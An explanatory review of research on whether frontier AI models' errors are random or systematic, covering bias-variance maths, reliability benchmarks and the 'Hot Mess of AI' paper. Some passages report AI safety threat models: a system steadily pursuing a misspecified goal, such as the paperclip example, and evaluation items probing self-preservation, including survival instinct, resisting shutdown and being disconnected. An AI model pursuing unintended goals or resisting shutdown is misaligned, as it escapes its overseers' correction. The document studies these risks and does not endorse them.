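# Random versus systematic errors in frontier AI models on long, hard tasks

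## What does it mean for a model's errors to be random or systematic?

Researchers call a language model's error systematic if the model makes the same mistake every time it is asked the same question, and random if it fails on one attempt and succeeds on the next. An ordinary test score does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

Suppose two models answer the same two questions. Model A always gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, while Model B gets each question right half the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%, so averaging scores over more attempts won't distinguish them. A single pass through the test may not either, because Model B also gets exactly one question right on half of its passes. The models can be told apart by repeating each question and comparing their answers to it. Over ten attempts at question 2, Model A gives ten wrong answers and Model B gives about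 five.

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task. The target is the outcome that counts as correct, such as the right letter in a multiple-choice test or a piece of code that passes its checks. Bias here means the distance between the target and the model's average outcome over many runs, not prejudice against social groups. Variance is how far single runs scatter around that average. Model A's failure on question 2 is all bias, because every run gives the same wrong answer. Model B has a lot of variance, but it also has some bias, because on average it is only half right. Statisticians have formulas for dividing total error between bias and variance, and most real models have both.

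*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) criticizes the usual way of testing AI for ignoring this difference. It points out that a system that fails predictably on certain tasks gets the same accuracy score as one that fails at random equally often. But a user would notice the difference. After watching Model A for a while, they would know to send question 2 to a human, but they would have no such rule for Model B because any of its answers might be wrong.

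The two kinds of error also need different fixes. Asking Model A question 2 again does not help; it needs more training, better information or a different instruction. Model B already gives the right answer in half its runs, so the problem is identifying that answer. With five attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, Model B would succeed 97% of the time. Without such a check, the gain from repeated attempts depends on whether its wrong answers differ from each other or are mostly the same.

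Whether errors are random or systematic also affects how far a system can be trusted. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system which handles 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. On their consistency scale, Model A would score 1, and Model B would score 0 given enough runs. Consistency stayed low for all 15 models, even though accuracy rose considerably over those two years.

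### Why the same prompt gives different outcomes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. The chosen token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next set of probabilities, so two runs that differ by one word can end in different answers.

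A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The number of people using the service can therefore slightly change a model's probabilities, which may be enough to change the token it picks when two are almost tied. When Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, the results matched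 exactly, which is evidence against many engineers' earlier explanation that parallel processing inside the chips was to blame.

The prompt can also change between runs. Evaluators often place a few solved examples before the real question, and using different examples can change the answer. Rewording a request can change it too. A customer might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and a reliable system would treat the two alike. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed widely in how well they handled rephrased instructions, though most handled technical faults without much trouble.

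Small differences like these matter more now than when models gave short answers. A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before its final answer, and two runs can diverge at any step. An agent also takes actions, which give its runs more chances to diverge. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, describe a coding agent as a language model inside a harness, a program that controls what information reaches the model, which tools the model may use and whether it continues. The model proposes an action, such as running a file. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model proposes the next action. The tools add some randomness too, for instance when a program takes longer than usual to respond. Researchers use the term "reasoning length" for the number of tokens or actions before the final outcome.

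*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems. The study ran each of three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, with ten passes over the problems for each configuration. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten passes, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

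A difference of a few points between passes can hide much more variation on individual problems, because a benchmark score averages over hundreds of them. A model that tossed a fair coin on each of 500 problems would still score within about two points of 50% on most passes. Repeated attempts at the same problem show the variation more clearly. In one of the harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average pass. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and only 15.5% every time. So on more than a third of the problems it had a mix of successes and failures, like Model B. On almost half it failed all five times, like Model A on question 2, though a model can also fail five times in a row on a problem it occasionally solves.

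Identical runs can produce results of varying quality even when none of them plainly fails. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents a working program that predicts flight delays, told them to improve it, and scored the predictions of the programs they delivered. They paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Scores typically varied more among runs of the same pairing than average scores varied between pairings. When two pairings were compared using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

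### The tests and their targets

Bias can be measured only against a fixed target, so research on random and systematic errors relies on a few tests that provide one. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. On the 198 hardest, known as GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. MMLU has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to the natural sciences. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and the model's code changes must pass tests that are hidden from it. Model-Written Evals contains questions about a model's own inclinations, such as whether it would accept a change to its training objective. The target is the answer that evaluators labelled as safe.

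A target can itself be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which isn't mentioned in the description, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use that name. A model that writes a correct solution with a different function name on every run will fail each time, and its failures will count as a systematic error even though the test is at fault.

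OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human-written fixes, evidently because those fixes were in their training data. This distorts results in the other direction, since memorised fixes can make a model look consistently right for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Studies that used the benchmark are still informative about how much results vary between runs, but their estimates of bias probably include some of the benchmark's own mistakes.

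### The safety question

The distinction also matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI, who have long worried that a very capable system might competently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The stock example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and does so at the expense of everything else, including humanity. Such a system has high bias and low variance, because its behaviour always departs from what people want in the same direction.

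An AI could also do harm without serving any goal, through actions that undermine one another and change from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, imagine a system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. Such a system is also unsafe, but it calls for different precautions. Erratic behaviour tends to show up early in testing, and engineers have long experience of containing it with redundancy and independent checks. A system with a steady wrong goal might behave well until that goal conflicts with human interests, and an extra copy of it would share the fault. Consistency alone therefore doesn't make an agent safe, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can score well on reliability while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

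In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. He proposed the hot mess theory, backed by a small survey in which experts judged smarter entities to be less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI*, presented at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences, set out to replace those judgements with measurements. Alexander Hägele of the Swiss university EPFL and Aryo Pradipta Gema of the University of Edinburgh led the work in the summer of 2025, in the first round of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme run by the company that makes the Claude models. Their co-authors were Henry Sleight of the research organisation Constellation, and Ethan Perez and Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic.

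The paper's central measure is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. This share is 0 when the model fails the same way on every run and 1 when its errors are entirely random. The first version of the paper called it "incoherence", and the authors later changed the term to "error-incoherence". The critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the original word because its technical definition differs from its ordinary English meaning.

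Hägele and colleagues report that the random share of error grew in every task and model they measured as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the random share stayed the same or grew with size. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, and that safety researchers should therefore give relatively more attention to goal misspecification (training a model towards an objective that differs from the one its developers intended).

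The models behind these claims were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, along with some very small models that the team trained for a controlled experiment. The paper calls the large ones frontier models, which was fair in the summer of 2025, but newer systems now score much higher. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini score between 74.5% and 75.5%, compared with 95.45% for the leader in September 2026. Artificial Analysis has measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores are bunched near the top. A model that misses one question in four makes plenty of errors to sort into random and systematic, but one that misses one in twenty makes only about ten on the whole of GPQA Diamond. Repeating the study on today's best models would therefore require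 harder tests.

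## How is a model's error split into bias and variance?

Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and two runs give 12 and 14. If error means squared distance from the true value, the runs have errors of 4 and 16, which average 10. The average estimate is 13, so the bias is 3 and the squared bias is 9. Each estimate is 1 away from that average, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and the variance add up to the average error of 10.

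This works for any set of numbers. Write Y for the outcome of a run, t for the target and m for the average outcome over many runs. A run's distance from the target has two parts, its distance from the average and the average's distance from the target:

Y − t = (Y − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(Y − t)² = (Y − m)² + 2(Y − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over all the runs. The distance m − t is the same in every run, while Y − m averages to zero because m is the average of Y. The middle term therefore disappears:

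average of (Y − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (Y − m)²

error = bias² + variance

The target does not appear in the variance, so researchers can measure variance without knowing the right answer. They can't do that with bias.

Hägele and colleagues use a measure called error-incoherence, which is variance divided by total error. In the example it is 1/10, so 9/10 of the error is systematic.

### Rerunning instead of retraining

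Textbooks apply the same formula to a different question. They ask how much a learning method's predictions would change if it were trained on different data. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos set aside a third of each of 30 data sets for testing, drew 100 random training sets from the rest, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions on the test cases. Variance here is how much the predictions of these separately trained models differ. The textbook formula also has a third term, noise, for error that even the best predictor could not avoid. For example, two patients with identical medical records may have different outcomes, so no prediction based on the records can be right for both.

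Hägele and colleagues run one trained model many times, and in some tests they vary the solved examples in the prompt. This takes much less compute than training a large model a hundred times, and it suits people who want to know how a particular model will behave.

Rerunning one model, instead of training several on different samples, also changes which errors count as systematic. Suppose a model has learned a false date from an unlucky sample of training text and repeats it on every run. In the textbook setting, that mistake contributes to variance, because models trained on other samples would mostly get the date right. When the same model is rerun, the mistake is all bias. A systematic error in this sense may therefore be specific to one training run, and a new model trained by the same method might not make it.

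### Tasks that a model passes or fails

Many tasks have only two outcomes. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1, and let p be the pass rate, the probability that a run succeeds. The average outcome is then p. A failed run has a squared error of 1 and a successful run has none, so the total error is 1 − p. The average outcome misses the target by 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)². A run lands 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, which gives

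variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Bias² and variance again add up to the total, since (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. On a single pass/fail task, the random share of error is therefore simply the pass rate. (If p is 1 there is no error to divide.)

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
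| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

A model can become more reliable and still have a higher error-incoherence, which is the share of its error that comes from variance. If its pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on every task, it makes a fifth as many errors, and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. But its bias² falls further, from 0.25 to 0.01, so its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

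For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances, add up the errors, and divide. With pass/fail tasks this is

error-incoherence = Σp(1 − p) / Σ(1 − p)

where Σ means the sum over all tasks. There is a simple way to read this number. Run every task equally often, put all the failed runs in a pile and draw one at random. The draw is more likely to come from a task with many failures, in proportion to 1 − p, and a new run of that task succeeds with probability p. The formula is the average of p with exactly those weights. Error-incoherence is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would succeed if someone ran the task again.

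Model A always gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, so rerunning a failed attempt never succeeds and its error-incoherence is 0. Model B gets each question right half the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A third model also has an average pass rate of 50%, but it passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its error-incoherence is only 0.18, because nine out of ten of its failures come from the second task, where a rerun succeeds only 10% of the time.

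On pass/fail tasks, error-incoherence can't exceed the average pass rate. It equals the average pass rate if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and is lower if some are harder than others, as they are in real tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many models on several tests, including one of 500 mathematics problems with about a thousand answers per problem from each model. The pass rates on individual problems were close to a U-shaped Beta distribution with parameters a and 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. In this distribution, a model nearly always solves some problems, nearly always fails others, and has fewer in between. If p is the pass rate on a problem, p(1 − p) averages a(1 − a)/2, and dividing by the average error 1 − a gives an error-incoherence of a/2. A model with 90% accuracy would then score about 0.45, instead of the 0.9 it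 would score if all problems were equally hard. Wang also found that better models have even more extreme pass rates, which would lower the figure further.

The share of a model's error that comes from variance, called error-incoherence, doesn't show how many errors the model makes. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which has very little error even though nearly all of it is random. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, however many it gets wrong.

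A reader argued to Sohl-Dickstein that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that pursue long tasks coherently. He replied that the companies are working to reduce the overall error rate, but are not putting meaningful effort into changing how much of it comes from bias or variance. Across a set of tasks, the same reduction in error can raise or lower error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a model always fails ten of 20 tasks and passes each of the other ten half the time. It averages 15 errors per run through the set, and its error-incoherence is 0.17. If training makes it fully reliable on five of the tasks it always failed, it averages 10 errors and its error-incoherence rises to 0.25. If training instead makes it fully reliable on the ten tasks it passed half the time, it also makes 10 errors, but its error-incoherence drops to 0. On any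 single pass/fail task, though, error-incoherence is always 1 minus the error, so reducing the error must also raise error-incoherence, at least until the errors vanish.

### Multiple-choice answers

A pass/fail score ignores differences between wrong answers. If a question has four options and A is correct, a model that switches only between B, C and D has a pass rate of 0, so the pass/fail formula counts all of its error as systematic. To include the variation among wrong answers, researchers can write each answer as a list of four numbers, one for each option. The correct answer is then (1, 0, 0, 0), and a run that chooses B is (0, 1, 0, 0).

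The Brier score takes the difference between the two lists for each option, squares it and adds up the squares. It is squared error in several dimensions, so the same derivation works option by option. Let q stand for the fraction of runs that choose a given option. A wrong run differs from the target in two places and has an error of 2, so the total error is 2(1 − q of the right option). The variance comes to 1 − Σq², which is also the chance that two independent runs give different answers. The random share is therefore

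(1 − Σq²) / 2(1 − q of the right option)

A model that guesses blindly scores 0.5, not 1, even though its answers are completely random. With four options, its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), while the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Its bias² is therefore (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = ¾, and its variance is 1 − 4 × (¼)², which is also ¾. The score is 0.5 for any number of options. In this technical sense, a model is biased whenever its average answer differs from the right one, even if it favors no particular wrong answer.

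#### The cross-entropy version

Hägele and colleagues' main measure for multiple-choice questions uses cross-entropy instead of squared distance. Cross-entropy is also what language models learn to minimise when they predict text. A run gives each option a probability, and its error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. That is 0 if the probability was 1, and 0.69 if it was ½, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. With y for the target and f for a run's probabilities, the decomposition is

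average of (−Σ y log f) = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

The sums run over the answer options. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σ a log(a/b), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right is the bias² and the second is the variance. Without the minus sign on the left, which the formula printed in the paper omits, errors would be negative.

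The central answer f̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities from different runs, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. For each option, the geometric mean is found by averaging the logarithms of its probabilities and converting the result back into a probability. Suppose there are two options, and one run gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.745, but the rescaled geometric mean is 0.91, because a nearly certain run has much more influence on it.

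The decomposition is easy to check. Let Z be the sum of the geometric means before rescaling, so that log f̄ for each option equals the average of log f, minus log Z. Putting this into the definition of KL gives

variance = −log Z

bias² = −(average of log f for the right option) + log Z

In the sum of the two, log Z cancels, and what remains is the total cross-entropy error.

Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, explains why the two versions need different averages. Take any smooth bowl-shaped function F and draw its tangent at a point y. The gap between the curve and the tangent at another point x is the Bregman divergence from F:

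D(x‖y) = F(x) − F(y) − F′(y)(x − y)

If F is x², this gap is (x − y)², the squared error. If F is x log x, summed over the options, it is the KL divergence. Pfau proves that expected error splits exactly into bias and variance for every function of this kind, if the central answer is the point where the slope of F equals its average slope over the runs. The slope of x² is 2x, so for squared error the central answer is the ordinary average of the runs. The slope of x log x is log x + 1, so for KL it is found by averaging the logarithms instead.

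#### When a run gives only a letter

In the cross-entropy version, a model that names a single wrong letter would get an infinite error, because the correct option has probability 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Hägele and colleagues therefore add 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale, which limits the error for a wrong letter to about 27.6.

This tiny number has a large effect on the results. Every run now looks nearly certain of its answer, and the most common answer dominates the geometric mean. If 18 of 30 runs choose A and 12 choose B, the ordinary average gives A a probability of 0.6, but the geometric mean gives it 0.996. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, derived approximate formulas for this case. Let g be the fraction of runs that give the right answer, h the fraction that give the model's most common answer, and L the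 cost of a wrong letter, 27.6. Then

error ≈ (1 − g)L

bias² ≈ (h − g)L

variance ≈ (1 − h)L

If the model's most common answer is right, g equals h and the bias is zero. All of the error then counts as variance, however rarely the model is wrong. For a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of runs whose answer differs from the model's most common answer to that question, divided by the number of wrong runs. It does not measure the chance that a rerun succeeds.

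Graham and colleagues checked this by making up answers to a three-option question and scoring them with the code that Hägele's team released. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, while one right answer and eight identical wrong ones scored 0.125. Nine answers split evenly among the three options, as if the model were guessing, scored 0.940.

For four options, the formula with Z gives a similar result. A guesser's average error is ¾ × 27.6, or 20.7. The four geometric means are equal, so the central answer gives the right option a probability of ¼, and the bias is log 4, or 1.39. The remaining 19.3 is variance, a share of 0.93. No four-option question whose most common answer is right can have a lower share. But the share also depends on the number added to avoid infinities. With 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻¹², the same guesser's share would be 0.73.

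The versions can give very different results for the same answers, as these four-option cases show. The right answer is always A, and the last column uses single letters and the added 10⁻¹².

| Answers over many runs | Pass/fail share | Brier share | KL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10% A, 90% B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 25% each | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
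| B, C and D equally often, never A | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Hägele and colleagues report that Brier and KL gave qualitatively similar trends in their experiments, but an error-incoherence of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. Under the KL version with single-letter answers, it could come from a good model that rarely makes mistakes or from one that guesses at random.

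#### Why the simplest version fails

The most obvious way to measure error on a multiple-choice question is to score a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1. The pass/fail calculation above uses the same scores, but its average outcome can be a fraction such as 0.5, which no single run can produce. The 0/1 version instead uses the model's most common answer as the central one. The bias is 0 if that answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance is the fraction of runs that give a different answer.

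When a model's most common answer is right, every run that departs from it is wrong, so variance adds to the error. When the most common answer is wrong, a departing run may be right, so variance can reduce the error. Domingos therefore multiplies the variance by a factor, which is +1 when the most common answer is right and otherwise minus the probability that a departing run is right. Hägele and colleagues describe the factor as either 1 or −1, which is correct only when there are two options. Suppose 60% of runs choose B, 20% choose C and 20% choose the right answer, A. The error is 0.8, the bias is 1 because B is wrong, and the variance is 0.4, the share of runs that don't choose B. Half of those runs are right, so Domingos' factor is −0.5, and 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 gives the correct error of 0.8. A factor of −1 would give 0.6.

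Because the sign of the variance term changes from question to question, the average bias and variance over a whole test don't add up to the average error. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 80% of runs, and on another gives the same wrong answer in 80% of runs and the right one in the rest. The average error is 0.5, but the average bias is 0.5 and the average variance is 0.2, which add up to 0.7. The variance can't sensibly be called a share of the error, so Hägele and colleagues show 0/1 bias and variance but don't compute error-incoherence from them.

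Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a decomposition clean if its parts add up to the expected error, the variance does not depend on the target, and the bias depends on the runs only through one central answer. He proves that, under mild conditions, only Bregman divergences and rescaled versions of them have a clean decomposition. Squared error and KL divergence qualify, but the 0/1 error does not, so redefining its bias and variance would not give it a clean decomposition.

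### Letting models state probabilities

A model that must name one letter can't show that it is unsure. Hägele and colleagues therefore also asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini to reason through each question and give the probability that each option is correct. The paper's main multiple-choice results for these three models use those probabilities, while its results on model size come from open models that answered with single letters. Hägele and colleagues report that the three models behaved qualitatively the same in both formats. The models rarely gave malformed answers, with the highest rate being 1.8%, for o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting.

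When a model has no information about which option is correct, its error-incoherence depends heavily on the answer format. If it picks letters at random, its error-incoherence under KL is 0.93. If it instead states 25% for every option on every run, its answers never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0 and its error counts as purely systematic, even though the stated probabilities honestly reflect its uncertainty.

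Using stated probabilities doesn't remove the influence of the added 10⁻¹² either, because a model may give the right answer a probability of exactly 0. Suppose 29 runs give the right answer 90% and one gives it 0. The 29 runs have errors of about 0.1 each and the other has an error of 27.6, so that one run accounts for 90% of the total error.

When Hägele and colleagues could not read an answer, they assigned a probability of 25% to each option. This affected the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, which served as comparisons for the Qwen3 results on model size. Under KL, such an answer has an error of 1.39, a twentieth of the error for a wrong letter. Under Brier, its error is 0.75, more than a third of the 2 for a wrong letter. Formatting failures can therefore change the two measures by different amounts, which Hägele and colleagues give as a reason for small differences between their KL and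 Brier results.

### Software tasks

SWE-bench Verified normally gives a model credit for a task only if its code passes all the relevant tests. Hägele and colleagues use a finer measure, which they call coverage error. For each run, they record a 1 for every test that the code passes and a 0 for every test that it fails. The coverage error is the fraction of failed tests, averaged over runs. Each test is a small pass/fail task, so the earlier formulas apply. If u is the fraction of runs that pass a given test, then for each task

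error = average of (1 − u) over its tests

bias² = average of (1 − u)² over its tests

variance = average of u(1 − u) over its tests

Coverage error gives partial credit to code that fixes most of a problem, but it can also classify a systematic failure as partly random. Suppose a task has two tests, and the model's code fails the first in half of the runs and the second in the other half. The model never solves the task, so its error is entirely systematic by the benchmark's pass/fail score. By coverage error, it passes each test half the time, and its error-incoherence is 0.5. Both figures are correct, but the pass/fail figure matters more to someone who needs working software.

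Some tests check that the model's changes have not broken anything, and the original program already passes these. A run that reaches the limit of 250 messages or one hour counts as having changed nothing, so it passes those tests and fails the ones that the repair should fix. If a model reaches either limit on every attempt, its failures therefore look systematic, even if it tried something different each time.

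### Answers without a single target

Some questions have many acceptable answers. Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from Model-Written Evals, the set of questions about a model's own inclinations, and let models reply in their own words. They used an OpenAI program to convert each final answer, without the reasoning before it, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For each question, they averaged the embeddings of 30 answers and computed the embeddings' average squared distance from that mean.

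Embeddings of open-ended answers give a variance, which needs no target, but not a bias, because no single embedding represents the right answer. For example, a model could decline to resist shutdown in a hundred different wordings, all acceptable and each with a different embedding. Without a bias, there is no total error to divide by, so the results for open-ended answers measure the amount of scatter, not its share of the error. If scatter increases, systematic error may have increased just as much.

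Embeddings also vary with wording and emphasis, even when the position stays the same. Graham and colleagues asked models each open-ended question 20 times and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the replies into positions that contradict each other. It found an average of 1.5 positions per question, while grouping embeddings of the same replies by distance produced 6.3 groups. Their OpenAI embedding model was smaller than the one Hägele's team used, and the number of groups depends on how close two replies must be to count as one. But the gap suggests that much of the scatter in embeddings comes from wording or emphasis rather than a change of position.

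For a controlled experiment, Hägele's team trained small models to imitate a routine that moves step by step towards a target, the lowest point of a mathematical function. The team ran the models once from each of 4,096 starting points, at temperature 0, so the models made no random choices. The variance therefore reflects differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts at the same task.

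### How many runs are enough?

Researchers estimate bias and variance from a limited number of runs. For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues drew ten sets of solved examples to place before each question and ran the model three times with each set, for 30 runs per question. To save computing time, they used only 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. On SWE-bench and Model-Written Evals, they ran each task 30 times with the same context. The variance therefore includes sensitivity to the examples in the prompt only on GPQA and MMLU.

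A limited sample makes errors look more systematic than they are. Researchers measure the runs' scatter around an average computed from those same runs, and the runs lie closer to that average than to the true one. With R independent runs, the measured variance is on average (R − 1)/R of the true variance, and the missing part is counted as bias². Multiplying the variance by R/(R − 1) and subtracting the increase from bias² corrects this. If the outcomes 12 and 14 from the first example were a sample of many possible runs, the corrected variance would be 2 instead of 1, and the corrected bias² would be 8 instead of 9.

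Measuring variance from a limited number of runs underestimates it, but with 30 runs the effect is small. On pass/fail tasks, a true error-incoherence of 0.60 would be measured as 0.58. With five runs it would be measured as 0.48, and with one run as 0, because a single run can't show scatter. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but in the multiple-choice tests, groups of three runs share the same solved examples. If all the scatter came from the examples, there would in effect be only ten independent runs, and the measured variance would be 10% too low instead of 3%.

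Wang points out that adding questions does not fix this, because if the estimate for every question is off in the same direction, the average over questions stays off by the same amount. In a test with five answers per question, one of Wang's variance estimates had a typical error of 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 questions. Kohavi and Wolpert had already warned in 1996, in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, that simply counting frequencies gives biased estimates of both terms.

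Hägele and colleagues write that they know of no unbiased estimators for their KL and Brier measures. The ordinary correction does work for the Brier score's bias² and variance separately, because the score is squared error applied to each option, but the KL version has no such simple fix. The team instead checked how many runs it takes for the estimates to settle. They ran o3-mini 100 times on each GPQA question, drew random samples of different sizes from those runs, and recomputed bias and variance for each sample. The averages over all questions levelled off at around 30 runs.

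Figures for individual questions need more than 30 runs. If a model fails a question 1% of the time, 74% of 30-run samples will contain no failures. Averages over many questions are therefore much more reliable than the error-incoherence measured on any single question.

### What if the target is wrong?

All of these calculations assume that the answer key is right. Hägele and colleagues set the noise term of the textbook formula to zero, which assumes that no labels are wrong and no questions have unpredictable answers. The flawed tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified break this assumption. They create a false bias that running the model more times does not remove, and they can also distort comparisons between small and large models.

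Goal misspecification is a separate source of bias. Hägele and colleagues describe it by splitting bias into two parts:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

A model that has learned its training objective perfectly may still have a large bias if that objective differs from what its developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe that bias from this mismatch was negligible in their tasks, where the right answer is nearly always the intended one. Their measurements therefore cover errors that models make when the objective is sound, and give almost no information about how large this bias would be when the objective is flawed.

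## Do errors become more random as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer?

When models reason longer, a larger share of their errors is random. Hägele and colleagues found this in every test they used, and they call it their most robust finding. It held both when they compared different questions and when they compared long and short runs of the same question. It is much less clear that long reasoning causes the randomness, because telling a model to think more, if anything, made its errors less random.

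### Comparing one question with another

For each model, the team averaged the reasoning length of all 30 runs on a question, sorted the questions by that average, and split them into groups of equal size. They then calculated each group's error-incoherence, the share of its error that is random. They measured reasoning length in tokens on GPQA and Model-Written Evals, and in actions on SWE-bench, where the model works as an agent.

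Error-incoherence rose as reasoning got longer for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models showed the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. o4-mini had higher error-incoherence than the others even where it reasoned briefly, while o3-mini's rose more steeply.

Systematic error can grow even as the random share of error rises. On GPQA, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, and variance grew faster. For example, if systematic error (bias²) doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while random error (variance) quadruples from 0.05 to 0.2, the random share rises from a third to a half. The GPQA trend had the same direction under the Brier and KL measures, so it does not depend on the tiny number that the KL version adds to avoid infinite errors.

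On SWE-bench, the team also sorted the tasks by total output tokens and by reasoning tokens alone, and the random share of errors rose with both counts. Sonnet 4's reasoning count leaves out most of its work, though, because the test software was set up so that the model reasoned only before its first action. o3-mini did badly overall but, unusually, solved more of the tasks on which it took more actions, perhaps because it stopped early on the others.

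The results from Model-Written Evals, a set of questions about a model's own inclinations, are weaker. The main plot covers questions about a survival instinct, and the results for other topics were noisier. The team's plots of the multiple-choice results leave out topics that showed no noticeable trend, so readers can't tell how often the pattern was missing. In the open-ended version, replies generally varied more when models reasoned for longer, with a few exceptions, but that version doesn't measure what share of the error is random. The paper prints one example, a question about being disconnected on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run. The team chose it because its variance was among the highest in the set.

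### What reasoning length stands for

Hägele and colleagues use reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty. Accuracy fell as average length rose, and different models, even those from different companies, tended to reason longest about the same questions. This overlap suggests that length depends at least partly on the question, not only on the habits of one model.

Human judgements of difficulty fit less well. People rated the difficulty of GPQA's questions, but the models' average reasoning length was about the same in the three hardest categories. Questions that people find harder may not be harder for a model, which may answer a question about an obscure fact correctly but make mistakes in a long calculation. In this research, "harder" therefore roughly means that the model reasons for longer.

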